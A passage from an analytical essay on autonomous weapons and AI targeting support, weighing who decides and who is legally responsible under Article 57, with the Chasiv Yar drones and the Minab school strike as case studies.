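Jamming is the most immediate reason to want these weapons. The Zaporizhzhia drones have no link for electronic warfare to cut, as dev.ua points out, so the city's defenders have had to try other methods. According to Tom's Hardware, they have hung about 240 miles of netting to stop drones and surrounded propane tanks with tilted plastic sheeting meant to confuse image recognition. If the sheeting works, it makes a real target fail to match the weapon's criteria.

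Militaries may let a weapon select and attack targets by itself because a battery under missile attack may have less time than a person needs to check a track and order a launch. Autonomous weapons can also help in distant places. Blanchard and Bruun write that they can extend operations to where signals are late or absent, or where the danger to soldiers is too great, and can keep searching for a long time.

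These arguments justify different amounts of autonomy. Jamming in the last few hundred meters is a good reason to let a drone follow a truck that its pilot has already marked, but a poor reason to let it find its own target. The speed of missiles is a reason for automatic fire in air defense, where the weapon stays in one place and waits for an attack. Only a long search out of radio contact, when nobody knows beforehand exactly what is there, requires a weapon that selects its own targets on enemy ground.

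Even fast defenses may keep a human approval step. Kokhanovskyy's current company, Aero Center, which was not involved in the 2024 test, is building a system of 64 interceptor drones that launch automatically and fly at up to 450 kilometers an hour. RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"* reports that two people will run the whole system and that an operator will give the final command to hit each target. This should work well against one drone at a time. But if all 64 interceptors reached their targets within two minutes, each operator would have to give 32 commands, one every 3.75 seconds.

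According to Glavcom, Anthony King of the University of Exeter told New Scientist that human control is still more effective than full autonomy at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical.

### Streets, surprises and surrender

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but objects to using them in close combat on the ground. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers try to work out which from behavior and context, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

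Ramos's own experience complicates his argument. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts and reports from snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in a certain place. He authorized his men to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Human judgment can therefore fail even when several sources agree, and Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions. His case against autonomy depends on people doing better than software in a crowded street. This is plausible, but he supports it with examples and no measurements. Autonomy is also less safe in the sky than he suggests, since Patriot's two errors in 2003 happened there, with no rubble or crowds to confuse the radar.

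Any classifier can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, since its developers can test it only in conditions they have thought of. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns about future weapons that keep learning after deployment. A test of such a weapon in March may reveal little about its behavior in June, especially if the enemy has been feeding it misleading data through camouflage and deception. According to the article, neither the drones near Chasiv Yar nor the one in Zaporizhzhia kept learning after deployment.

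What went wrong is also hard to investigate. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon without a data link may leave behind no video or operator logs, so investigators can't easily check whether an attack was lawful. One example is the uncertainty about Chasiv Yar, where the people looking for evidence had launched the drones themselves.

Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate help protect civilians if soldiers know where the civilians are. A munition that searches a stretch of front line with no civilians for 20 minutes is much less dangerous to them than one sent to a gas station in a city.

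The limits do much less to protect a soldier who surrenders. The law of armed conflict forbids attacking him from the moment he clearly gives up, but he is still in the same area, wearing the same uniform, and the time limit hasn't run out. A pilot with a video link can see his raised hands and call off the attack. An autonomous weapon would have to recognize the gesture reliably, through smoke and from above, or attack only things that can't surrender, such as radars. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the ten quadcopters flew for about ten minutes before they began to search, and nobody was there to accept a soldier's surrender during that time.

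## Whether comparing data with human-set criteria is deciding

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, soldiers near Chasiv Yar chose an area and a loose description of what to hit, and software on ten quadcopters picked out the people who died. The software did this only by comparing camera images with criteria people had given it. Although it is natural to say that the software decided to kill those people, many would say that making such a comparison isn't deciding.

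### The argument that people have already decided

Suppose an army's staff adopts a rule at noon to attack any vehicle longer than seven meters that uses the depot road after dark. At 21:40, a sensor measures a truck on the road at 8.1 meters. The machine supplied only the truck's length, which a soldier could have measured with a tape without deciding anything. The attack follows from that length and the staff's rule, so the staff decided on it at noon.

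This is a good argument against a staff that blames the sensor. The rule was bound to cover buses, and the people who adopted it could have known that.

This argument is weakest where it moves from the rule to the truck. At noon, nobody on the staff knew that this truck existed. If it was taking a family home, the officer who wrote the rule can truthfully say that he decided only to accept some chance of killing people like them, which is serious but different from deciding to kill them.

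Armies don't usually describe setting the criteria as the whole decision either. The essay in E-International Relations describes the "decision point" in US doctrine, a moment in an operation when the staff expects that the commander will have to choose. Planners list the possible courses of action beforehand, along with the events that call for each one, in a table called the decision support matrix. An entry might be that the reserve moves to the crossroads if enemy tanks cross the northern bridge.

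When the tanks cross, the criterion is met, but doctrine still expects the commander to make a decision rather than just pass on the order. Writing the spreadsheet doesn't settle everything, because he might notice that only three tanks have crossed and suspect a trick. The essay also cites the military sociologist Anthony King, who thinks decision points can make command too inflexible. His criticism suggests that commanders have to do more than apply the criteria.

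### The same argument covers an autonomous weapon

Suppose the staff loads its rule into a circling munition instead. People still set the criteria, and the machine still only checks whether a truck meets them. If that shows that people made the decision, they also made it when a munition with no radio link kills someone nine hours after launch. So the argument doesn't distinguish support software from an autonomous weapon.

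Someone could accept this and say that neither kind of machine decides anything. The United Kingdom came close to that position in 2018. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that it told a group of UN experts that systems like Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles and aircraft, can detect a target using parameters that a controller specifies, but can't both detect and select one using their own reasoning. This is a very high bar, since Sari notes that autonomous weapons are widely assumed not to define their own target sets. If a weapon must set its own criteria to select a target, there may be no autonomous weapons at all, and what the quadcopters were doing would need another name.

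Under CCW GGE LAWS (2025), a draft from the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, a system can count as autonomous even if "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)". A June 2026 version keeps this idea but, as Sari quotes it, excludes a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". A weapon therefore stays in the category if they specify only a type of truck, but not if they choose a particular truck. The wording may still change, because in November 2026 governments gave the group two years to develop an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports.

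Blanchard and Bruun draw a similar distinction between general decisions made in advance and the particular decision about a given target. They add that both AI-assisted and autonomous systems can require people to choose target types as early as the design stage. An engineer who chose the class "truck" two years before an attack therefore made a general decision that affects it, whether the software informs an officer or steers a munition. The two kinds of system differ in whether a person later makes a decision about the particular truck.

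It isn't always obvious whether a decision is particular or general. In a UN transcript of the experts' final session, a delegation supports putting the word "specific" before "group of targets". Without that word, "every truck on this road tonight" might count as a group of targets, and a general decision would then count as a particular one.

Timing causes a similar problem. In another UN transcript, a delegation objects to making the exception depend on the moment of engagement as well as on the target. It argues that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the target. This is convincing for a missile that arrives a minute later, but less so for a drone that follows a marked truck for two hours, because the truck may stop to pick up children on the way.

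### If every comparison is a decision

The opposite view is that a machine decides whenever it compares something with a criterion, but this makes the word "decide" too broad to distinguish what a filter does from what a general does. Many radars have a filter that drops echoes from slow objects, such as birds and rain, so that operators don't have to look at them. If the filter checks 10,000 echoes a second and each check is a decision, it makes 36 million decisions an hour. Wood, Robbins and colleagues make a similar objection in *Stop Saying "AI"* to a popular definition of AI as the study of agents that "do the right thing", pointing out that a toaster does the right thing when it toasts bread.

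But a filter can matter a great deal. If an enemy drone flies below the cutoff speed, the filter drops it and the operators never see it. The filter uses the same comparison to remove a bird, but with the drone the comparison is important because lives depend on it and nobody checks the result.

Sari doesn't count mines as autonomous weapons because they typically apply no discriminating criteria and only react to whatever sets them off. But a mine that needs a load of 150 kilograms to go off does apply a criterion, since it distinguishes a truck from a person on foot. Sari gives a better reason for excluding mines when comparing them with the radar-hunting Harpy drone, which is that mines don't search for anything.

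### Choosing among alternatives

Sari's own account falls between these extremes. Sari defines selecting as choosing between alternatives, which requires several candidates, some criteria, and a step that puts some candidates ahead of others. This definition does not require understanding or intention, so a machine can carry out the step.

Sari also distinguishes finding something out from choosing. Labeling an object a truck is a finding, but putting that truck on a strike list ahead of another is a choice, because it commits the army to one course of action over others. Sari counts selecting a target as a choice, citing the International Criminal Court's definition of directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". A flag is partly a finding, because it records that the truck scored above the threshold, and partly a choice, because it moves the truck to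 the next stage.

NATO's procedure for planned attacks involves many such choices. Political leaders approve the kinds of targets that staffs may work on. Staffs put specific objects on a candidate list, check the intelligence about them and review whether each is a lawful target. They then nominate some of the approved targets for the coming period and rank them. The commander approves the ranked list. Before firing, a crew must confirm that the object it is aiming at is the one on the list.

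The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* notes that before launch, people choose the criteria, build the profile and set how confident a match must be. Sari concludes that because people always do some of this work, target selection isn't fully automated even with an autonomous weapon.

That is correct, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, since people could make every general choice and leave every particular one to the machine. Sari describes an arrangement like this, modeled on Israel's SPICE-250 guided bomb. People choose the classes of target, such as mobile air defenses and self-propelled artillery, and decide how the weapon should prioritize them. The weapon then finds the individual vehicles, ranks them, divides the attack among them and tracks each one until impact. (The real bomb normally gets an assigned target before release. Its manufacturer leaves it to the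 user's policy whether it may attack something else if it can't find that target.)

Suppose there are 200 vehicles in the area, 12 of them fit the profile, and the weapon can hit one. The criteria people set have ruled out 188 vehicles, but the last step determines which of the remaining 12 is hit. If the weapon ranks the 12, its software makes the choice that Sari describes. If it attacks the first match it finds, it doesn't compare the 12 with each other, and which driver dies depends on where the search happened to begin.

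### Decisions spread over many people and steps

The decision to use force may not happen at a single moment. Blanchard and Bruun, citing the targeting researcher Merel Ekelhof, describe the use of force as the result of a series of interdependent decisions by many people. The E-International Relations essay compares this process to a recipe, in which using chili powder instead of nutmeg makes a different dinner.

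This is a realistic picture of a military headquarters, but something can change the result without deciding it. Fog on the depot road, for example, changes which trucks the drone films. Someone who labeled one training image two years ago also had a small effect on the outcome, but an officer who can refuse the strike can settle it. The essay leaves open the question of at what point in such a process anyone can identify who is responsible.

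The recipe comparison draws attention to the vehicles nobody considers, such as the forty that the software left off the list when it ranked our truck first. The software's comparison was one step among several for the truck, but it was the last step for the other forty because nobody looked at them afterward. So even support software can settle by itself what people will not look at.

Being left out usually protects the driver of a car that scored too low, but it endangers the army if one of the forty vehicles is a rocket launcher about to fire. If the software leaves out an ambulance parked behind the truck, the people in it may die because of a comparison that nobody thinks of as a decision to attack.

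### Criteria that nobody wrote

The argument that people have already made the decision is strongest for a written rule. It also holds fairly well for the Harpy, a drone that compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of known hostile radars and aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. Sari points out that the hostile signal the drone checks for is also the feature that defines the category of target. An engineer could print out the library and show which entry matched.

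People choose the type of target the SPICE-250 looks for, but according to its manufacturer, it uses deep learning to learn what that type looks like. The criteria it checks therefore come from training, and they are stand-ins for the target itself, such as patterns of light and shape that usually go with an artillery piece.

Suppose developers train a truck classifier twice on the same 20,000 labeled images, changing only the random starting weights. If each version is right about 98% of vehicles, it mislabels 20 out of 1,000. If the two versions make none of the same mistakes, they disagree about 40 vehicles. People made the same deliberate choices both times, so the label on each of those 40 vehicles depends on the random starting weights. People had therefore not already decided about those vehicles when they set the criteria.

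The two versions could disagree on at most forty labels. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they disagree on none, and the argument is stronger. Developers who want to claim that people set the criteria could run this check and publish the result. Even complete agreement would show only that the starting weights made no difference to these labels, not that anyone could state the criterion.

Wood and colleagues complain that calling all these systems "AI" hides such differences, even though an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. They prefer to discuss particular systems and avoid the word "AI" wherever possible.

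A single product can combine criteria that people write with criteria that a model learns. Palantir says that its MetaConstellation software can send an alert when events satisfy a rule the user has written, and it also uses machine learning to detect objects in images. An analyst might ask for an alert whenever three trucks stop at a depot within an hour. Anyone can read that rule, but it depends on what the vision model labels a truck, and nobody can state the criterion the model uses.

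It is much easier to ask whether a particular alert, connected in a particular way, decides anything than to ask whether AI does. But being more specific doesn't settle what a decision is. Wood and colleagues adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of AI, which lists "decisions" among the things a system can generate, along with predictions and recommendations.

### Five tests

The problems so far suggest five questions to ask about a particular target.

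Who fixed the criterion? If people didn't, then the argument that they have already decided can't get started.

Someone who adopts a trained classifier knows how it performed in tests but may not be able to state the criterion it applies. With a written rule, they would know roughly what it covers.

Who applied it to this target? This separates the general decision from the particular one.

The test of the fainting operator applies here too. If an attack would follow even if nobody acted after switching the system on, then the machine's comparison was enough to bring it about once the system was running.

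Who could have refused? An officer with the power to say no can settle the outcome, which fog and chili powder can't.

In the table below, all five systems use the same learned truck classifier, and people have connected it in different ways.

| System | Who fixed the criterion? | Can anyone state it? | Who applied it to this truck? | What if nobody acts? | Who could have refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
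| Sorted video feed | Developers, through labeled examples and training | No | Software sorted the footage, and an analyst judged the truck | No attack | The analyst and anyone who reviews the target later |
| Ranked target list | Developers and training, plus staff who chose what should rank high | Only the staff's priorities | Software ranked the truck, and an officer approved it | No attack | The officer |
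| Score with a threshold | Developers and training, plus staff who set the threshold | Only the threshold | Software flagged the truck, and an officer approved it | No attack | The officer |
| Attack unless vetoed | Developers and training, plus a commander who set the type, area and time | Only the commander's limits | Software, while a supervisor watched | Attack | The supervisor, until time runs out |
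| Autonomous engagement | Developers and training, plus a commander who set the type, area and time | Only the commander's limits | Software | Attack | Nobody after launch; before it, the commander, who didn't know about this truck |

The clearest test is what happens to the truck if nobody acts. With the sorted feed, the ranked list and the score with a threshold, it drives on. With the other two systems, the army attacks it. Asking who applied the criterion to this truck divides the systems in the same way, at least on paper. Both questions separate support from autonomy, which the argument from human-set criteria couldn't do.

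The answers about who fixed the criterion and whether anyone can state it barely change across the table. If the developers replaced the classifier with a written rule about length, those answers would change for all five systems, but an unanswered veto prompt would still end in an attack. How well people understand a criterion is a separate question from whether anyone makes a decision about the particular target.

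### Where the tests conflict

People chose the radar signatures that the Harpy searches for and can read them, but nobody chose the particular radar it attacks. When a rating system like Lavender is used, an officer approves each person by name, but nobody can fully explain why one man scored 80 and another 30.

Adding up the answers would not sensibly show which of the two leaves more to the machine, because how much each answer matters depends on what is likely to go wrong. A Harpy could mistake few civilian objects for a radar, so the main danger is to people near its target. A man's status can depend on what he is doing at the time, so it matters much more that someone makes a decision about him in particular and knows more than his score.

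Approval without review is another hard case. Suppose an officer clicks "accept" on 1,000 nominated targets without opening any of the files. This resembles a support system in that each attack requires a click, and the officer could refuse any of them. But the officer's clicks don't depend on anything about the individual targets, so the army would attack the same 1,000 targets if it replaced the officer with a device that pressed "accept" every five seconds.

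This officer made one general decision, to approve whatever the software proposed. A commander who launches an autonomous munition makes the same kind of decision. Unlike a commander who has no way to recall the munition, the officer can still stop after target 600. But the trucks approved up to then got no more human consideration than the munition's targets do.

An officer who approves 1,000 correct nominations without checking them has the same approval count as one who checks each carefully. To tell the two apart, someone would have to look at which files each officer opened and for how long, or add some false nominations and see who rejects them.

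A person can do more of the deciding by withholding a veto than by giving approval. Suppose a supervisor watches the truck for ten minutes, sees soldiers loading shells into it, and deliberately doesn't veto the strike. This system is autonomous by the test of what happens if nobody acts, but the supervisor still made a decision about this truck, unlike the officer clicking "accept". The test shows only what the system does by default, which matters most when people are tired, overloaded or out of contact.

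Negotiators at the UN have run into the same difficulty. Sari reports the objection that if "selecting" a target means giving the final approval, a system would fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon even if a person merely rubber-stamped its proposals. Sari proposes reading "select" broadly, so that it includes identifying targets, and then asking which tasks people perform and which they leave to the machine. This helps because software that has found, matched and ranked a truck has clearly done much of the selecting, even if a person gives the final approval.

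The June 2026 draft exempts a system when people "determine" the specific target, but the wording that Sari quotes sets no minimum for how closely they must examine it. An officer who approved 1,000 targets with one click each could claim to have determined all of them. The legal duty to verify a target requires more than a click, but it applies to the people planning the attack and doesn't define the weapon. Unless the draft specifies what determining a target involves, an army could keep a system out of the category by having someone press "accept" for each target.

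## Who answers for a wrongful attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets duties for anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one. They must make every practical check that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and they may not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the duty to verify is also customary law, as Sari notes, so it binds countries that haven't joined the treaty.

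Attackers must try to identify their targets correctly, but a mistake doesn't by itself break the rule. The diplomats who negotiated the protocol rejected wording that would have required attackers to ensure that they had identified every target correctly. An army that kills a farmer may therefore have obeyed the rule if it made every practical check and the results all indicated that the target was an ammunition truck. To show a violation, someone has to find a check that the army could have made and didn't.

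Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway's manual allows an attack if this is more likely than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the US requires an honest belief held in good faith. In the hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 71% of the people flagged at the high threshold were fighters, so a flag alone would meet Norway's standard. A flag at the low threshold would not, because only 27% of the people flagged were fighters. Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other, so one score wouldn't be enough.

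The British manual applies the duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. By that test, an officer who can reject a nominated target and a commander who launches a loitering munition both have the duty, but someone who labeled training images two years earlier probably doesn't.

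### Verification when a machine picks the target

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Before attacking a truck, for example, someone has to gather information about it, assess how reliable that information is, work out whether such a truck is a lawful target, and confirm that the truck they are about to hit is the one the information describes. Sari calls the last task individuation.

People can do all four tasks if an officer picks a truck in advance. If a munition searches for its own truck, they can finish only the legal task before launch, by establishing that ammunition trucks are lawful targets. The munition's sensors then gather the latest information, and its software selects the truck to attack by checking whether the match is good enough.

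Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object an army is about to attack, not a category of objects. Nobody can finish verifying before launch, because no particular truck, for example, has been identified yet. The duty continues while the munition circles, and the munition does the remaining checks. Sari thinks Article 57 allows this because it places the duty on people but doesn't limit the instruments they may use. If people can feasibly do the checks themselves, and would do them better than the munition, they generally have to.

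For the same reason, it is difficult to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody can weigh that harm against the military gain without knowing where the target is and who is near it. The weapon could send its images back to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the judgment itself, but almost all experts agree that current software isn't capable of this. Or it could abort the attack whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful to an army.

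The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a stricter position, maintaining that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Before activating an autonomous weapon, users must therefore assess every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. According to the ICRC, they can do this only if they strictly limit the weapon beforehand.

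Sari replies that this position, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon illegal, because people can't verify a target that nobody has selected yet. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, since they believe the law requires attackers to exercise discretion, which machines can't do. The ICRC wants to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and to restrict the rest.

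I think the ICRC has a better answer than Sari allows. A commander can verify every object in an area without knowing which one the weapon will attack. If reconnaissance shows that the only vehicles in a walled yard are six army trucks, a person has already checked whichever truck the weapon attacks. This could work for 20 minutes in a closed yard. It would fail on a public road, where a seventh truck could arrive, and there the ICRC's position really would rule the weapon out.

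Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, objects that some of the rules use words such as "recognize" and "doubt", which describe human thinking. Sari answers that the rule on doubt specifies what to do when information is insufficient, not who has to do it. A weapon can follow the rule by holding its fire when its confidence score is too low. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it relies heavily on the score, and software can give a high score to a wrong identification of a truck unlike any in its training images.

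The dispute affects what an investigator should look for. If the ICRC is right, the investigator should ask whether the commander could, at launch, vouch for every possible strike. If Sari is right, the commander may have been entitled to rely on the munition, so the investigator should ask whether the test results justified that reliance. Either way, the investigation is about people, and the UN expert group's June 2026 draft also states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

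### Four kinds of accountability

Under international law, a country is responsible for an attack if the people who carried it out were acting on its behalf and the attack broke one of the country's obligations. The claimant usually doesn't have to identify a guilty individual. If the claim is that the armed forces failed to verify the target, the claimant has to show that they skipped a feasible check. A country that is responsible owes reparation, which can include compensation. But few courts can hear such claims, and victims often depend on their own government to pursue them.

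Criminal liability depends on what a particular person intended and knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person commits the war crime of attacking civilians only by intentionally directing an attack against them. An officer who honestly believed that the truck was carrying shells lacks that intent, even if the belief was careless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required somewhat less in its case against General Stanislav Galić, holding that recklessness, or knowingly taking the risk, could be enough, but negligence could not.

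Judges don't have to accept an attacker's claim that a target was military. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeals judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, from the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. The court that tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town looked for credible intelligence that the target was military and found none. An officer who relied on an AI system's score of 0.87 would presumably have to explain why the score was credible.

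Command responsibility applies to a superior who fails to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. A prosecutor has to prove that the superior had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures. When a commander launches an autonomous weapon, the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime, because a weapon can't commit one. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, the commander can be criminally liable only for their own actions, such as ordering the launch.

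Military discipline usually requires the least proof. In the US armed forces, a person commits dereliction of duty by failing, even through neglect, to perform a duty they knew or reasonably should have known about. Superiors can also reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a trial. An officer who was ordered to watch the footage and didn't can be punished regardless of what they believed about the truck. But if the army's procedures allowed a 20-second review, an officer who spent 20 seconds may have complied with them.

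The same attack can have very different consequences for the state and for the individuals involved. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA, working without AI, had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and databases that should have exposed the error did not have the embassy's new address. The US paid China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia saw no basis for criminal charges against the aircrew or senior leaders, because others had given them the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

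### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what it does. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control its behavior. If the machine keeps changing its own rules as it gains experience, neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control it well enough to be justly blamed. Matthias thought society would have to stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

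Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and they don't control what it learns later. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will miss. But the more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it seems to blame the commander for its choices. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow believed a just war requires someone to be responsible for wrongful deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

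One reply is that the commander who deploys the weapon is responsible for the attack. If a commander can't predict what a weapon will do and sends it over a market anyway, the unpredictability is a reason to blame them. Marco Sassòli, another legal scholar Sari cites, thinks planners can be far from an attack in time and place, as long as they set the parameters and make sure the robot has the information it needs to apply them.

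This reply works well for a reckless commander but less well for a careful one. Suppose a commander chose an empty road, read good test results and limited the munition to 20 minutes, but the munition still killed a farmer who had driven across a field. It would be unfair to call the commander a criminal. But an ordinary shell with a faulty fuse can also kill a civilian despite a commander's care, and few people would conclude that artillery is unethical. Sparrow's argument holds only if the machine's choice is so independent that it breaks the link between the commander's decision and the death. A munition that compares images with a fixed profile seems much more like the shell.

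Others want the state to be liable. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons, even when no individual is criminally liable. That could help victims and give armies a reason to test their weapons. But it wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone to bear moral responsibility, and taxpayers who had no say in the launch would have to pay.

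Both replies assume that investigators can find out what happened. A more ordinary gap arises when somebody was at fault but nobody can prove it. This can happen with decision support software too, because dozens of people may have contributed to a target file, and each can blame someone else.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame for something they had little power to prevent. She compared human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the blame they take protects the system and its designers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

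Armies don't always blame the operator. After the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, CENTCOM blamed the plane's failed transponder. But software that requires human approval makes it easy to blame the officer who gave it, because the file records who clicked "accept". The file may not record who gave that officer 200 targets to review, or who decided that officers didn't need to see the footage.

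A fair investigation would ask whether the officer could have discovered the mistake and stopped the attack with the time and information available. If not, it should look at whoever set the pace and designed the review. The law gives this some support. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign wrote that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct their forces to use available technology to identify targets.

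### One wrongful strike in three arrangements

Suppose a strike near the depot kills a farmer and his two children. In all three versions of the story, the same classifier had labeled their truck an ammunition truck, but it was carrying flour.

| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person likely to be named | The officer who approved the strike | The supervisor who didn't stop it | The commander who launched the munition |
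| What they knew | The truck's label, score and stops, and anything else they opened | That an attack was coming, and what they could see at a glance | The target type, area, time limit and test results, but nothing about this truck |
| Easy to prove | They approved the strike | They were on duty and didn't veto it | They ordered the launch |
| Hard to prove | A practical check would have revealed the flour | They had enough time to notice the mistake and stop the attack | The risk was already too high at launch |
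| Records needed | What the screen showed, which files they opened and for how long, and messages from other units | When the alert appeared, how long they had, and what else needed their attention | The launch order, reports of civilians in the area, test results for similar conditions, and any images the munition transmitted |

When a human approves a strike, the case against that person can depend on a single message. If the liaison wrote at 21:15 that the depot was handing out flour, and the officer read this but still approved the strike, a prosecutor has evidence of what the officer knew. If the message sat unread in another system, the officer may have been careless or may have had no access to it, and someone would have to find out which before deciding on discipline. The country might be responsible either way if passing on the message was feasible.

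The supervisor's case is about a failure to act, which criminal law generally punishes only when the person had a duty to act and was able to. A supervisor who watched children climb onto the truck for a full minute had far more opportunity to act than one who had two seconds and 12 other alerts. In the second case, a good investigator would ask why one person was supervising so many attacks.

The commander who launched the munition may have known the chance of at least one mistake, which was 64% in the earlier example with 20 civilian trucks in the search area. The ICC has interpreted the Rome Statute as requiring that someone who didn't aim to cause a result was virtually certain it would happen, and 64% is well below that. A 64% chance might be enough for recklessness if the commander had read the test results. If the commander launched ten such munitions under the same conditions, the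 chance that at least one would target a civilian truck would be above 99.99%. A court would then have to decide whether to consider each launch separately or all ten together.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign in Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives a death toll of more than 165.

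The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials familiar with the findings. Many outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account, but they aren't independent sources. Preliminary findings that reporters described in early March also blamed "outdated" targeting information, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*.

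The school was on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that walls had since separated it from the compound and that it had its own entrances. Satellite images had shown a playground and sports markings for years. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

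If this account is right, the military had the information it needed but didn't put it where targeting staff would see it, and the staff failed to find that the entry was out of date. The legal judgment may have been correct for a Revolutionary Guard facility. Individuation also seems to have worked, since the missiles apparently hit the site on the list.

A better check seems to have been feasible, since the school was stationary and the images already existed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials blamed cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalize targets. Time pressure can make a check impractical, but this pressure came largely from US leaders' own plan.

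Additional Protocol I also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that certain places, including schools, are civilian. The rule wouldn't have helped here if the database entry left nobody in doubt.

### What AI had to do with it

Officials cited by Bloomberg said that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

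Both could be right. If Maven wasn't designed to check how old an entry was, it may have worked as intended while the staff relied on it for a check it didn't make. An investigator would want to know why they expected one. The training materials might have described such a check, or the staff might have assumed that software combining so many sources would detect a contradiction.

As The New Indian Express points out, the public evidence doesn't show that AI chose the school. If people made the final decision, as Admiral Cooper has said they always will, the strike had a human in the loop. The old database entry could have led to the same strike without Maven, as a similar failure led to a strike in Belgrade.

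According to Hindustan Times, Palantir later built tools to recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that CENTCOM has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Software should be good at finding entries not updated for ten years. But it can't find a 2019 note in a system it has no access to, so connecting the databases matters at least as much.

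### Who might answer for Minab

The case against the US as a country looks strongest because it does not require identifying who made the decisive mistake. But as of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the US had carried out the strike.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission went further, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, one in Minab and a second in Lamerd. That standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the finding isn't binding. A prosecutor would still have to show what particular people knew. An officer who saw only the Revolutionary Guard entry probably didn't intend to attack a school. The case would be stronger against someone who knew that many entries were years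 out of date and approved the list anyway. Neither the US nor Iran has joined the ICC, so a trial there is unlikely.

Discipline is more likely, and Elish's warning applies here. The officer who approved the target is easy to find, but the people who left the two systems unconnected, cut the civilian protection staff or set the schedule may have had much more influence on the result. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 seems to have done their job.

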